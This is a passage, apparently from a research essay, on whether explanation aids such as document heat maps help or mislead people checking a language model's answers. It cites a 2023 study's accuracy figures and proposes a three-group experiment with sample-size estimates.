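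*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages as aids for checking factual claims. On claims that ChatGPT explained correctly, people were right 87% of the time with its explanations, 79% with the passages and 61% with neither. On claims that it got wrong, the figures were 35%, 54% and 49%, in the same order. The passages helped less than correct explanations did, but they did not mislead people as the wrong explanations did.

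A heat map of a document resembles both aids. It points to text that the user can read and check, as a source does, but the shading may also make an answer look well supported. Suppose the leaflet says, "They are not suitable for children under twelve," and the model overlooks the "not" and tells a parent that a ten-year-old can take the tablets. The heat map could faithfully shade that sentence, because deleting it would change the answer. The parent will catch the mistake if they read the sentence, but may miss it if they only see that the answer comes from the leaflet.

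The related studies can't show which reaction is more common with perturbation scores. A direct test could use the same design as *HoT*, with three groups: one would see the real heat map, one the same amount of shading on random sentences, and one no shading. If people accept as many wrong answers with random shading as with the real heat map, the cause is the shading itself and not what it reveals about the model.

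If the effects were as large as those in *HoT*, a study would need about 36 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in accepted wrong answers. It would need about 300 per group to detect the much smaller gain on correct answers, so a small study could find the harm but miss the benefit.
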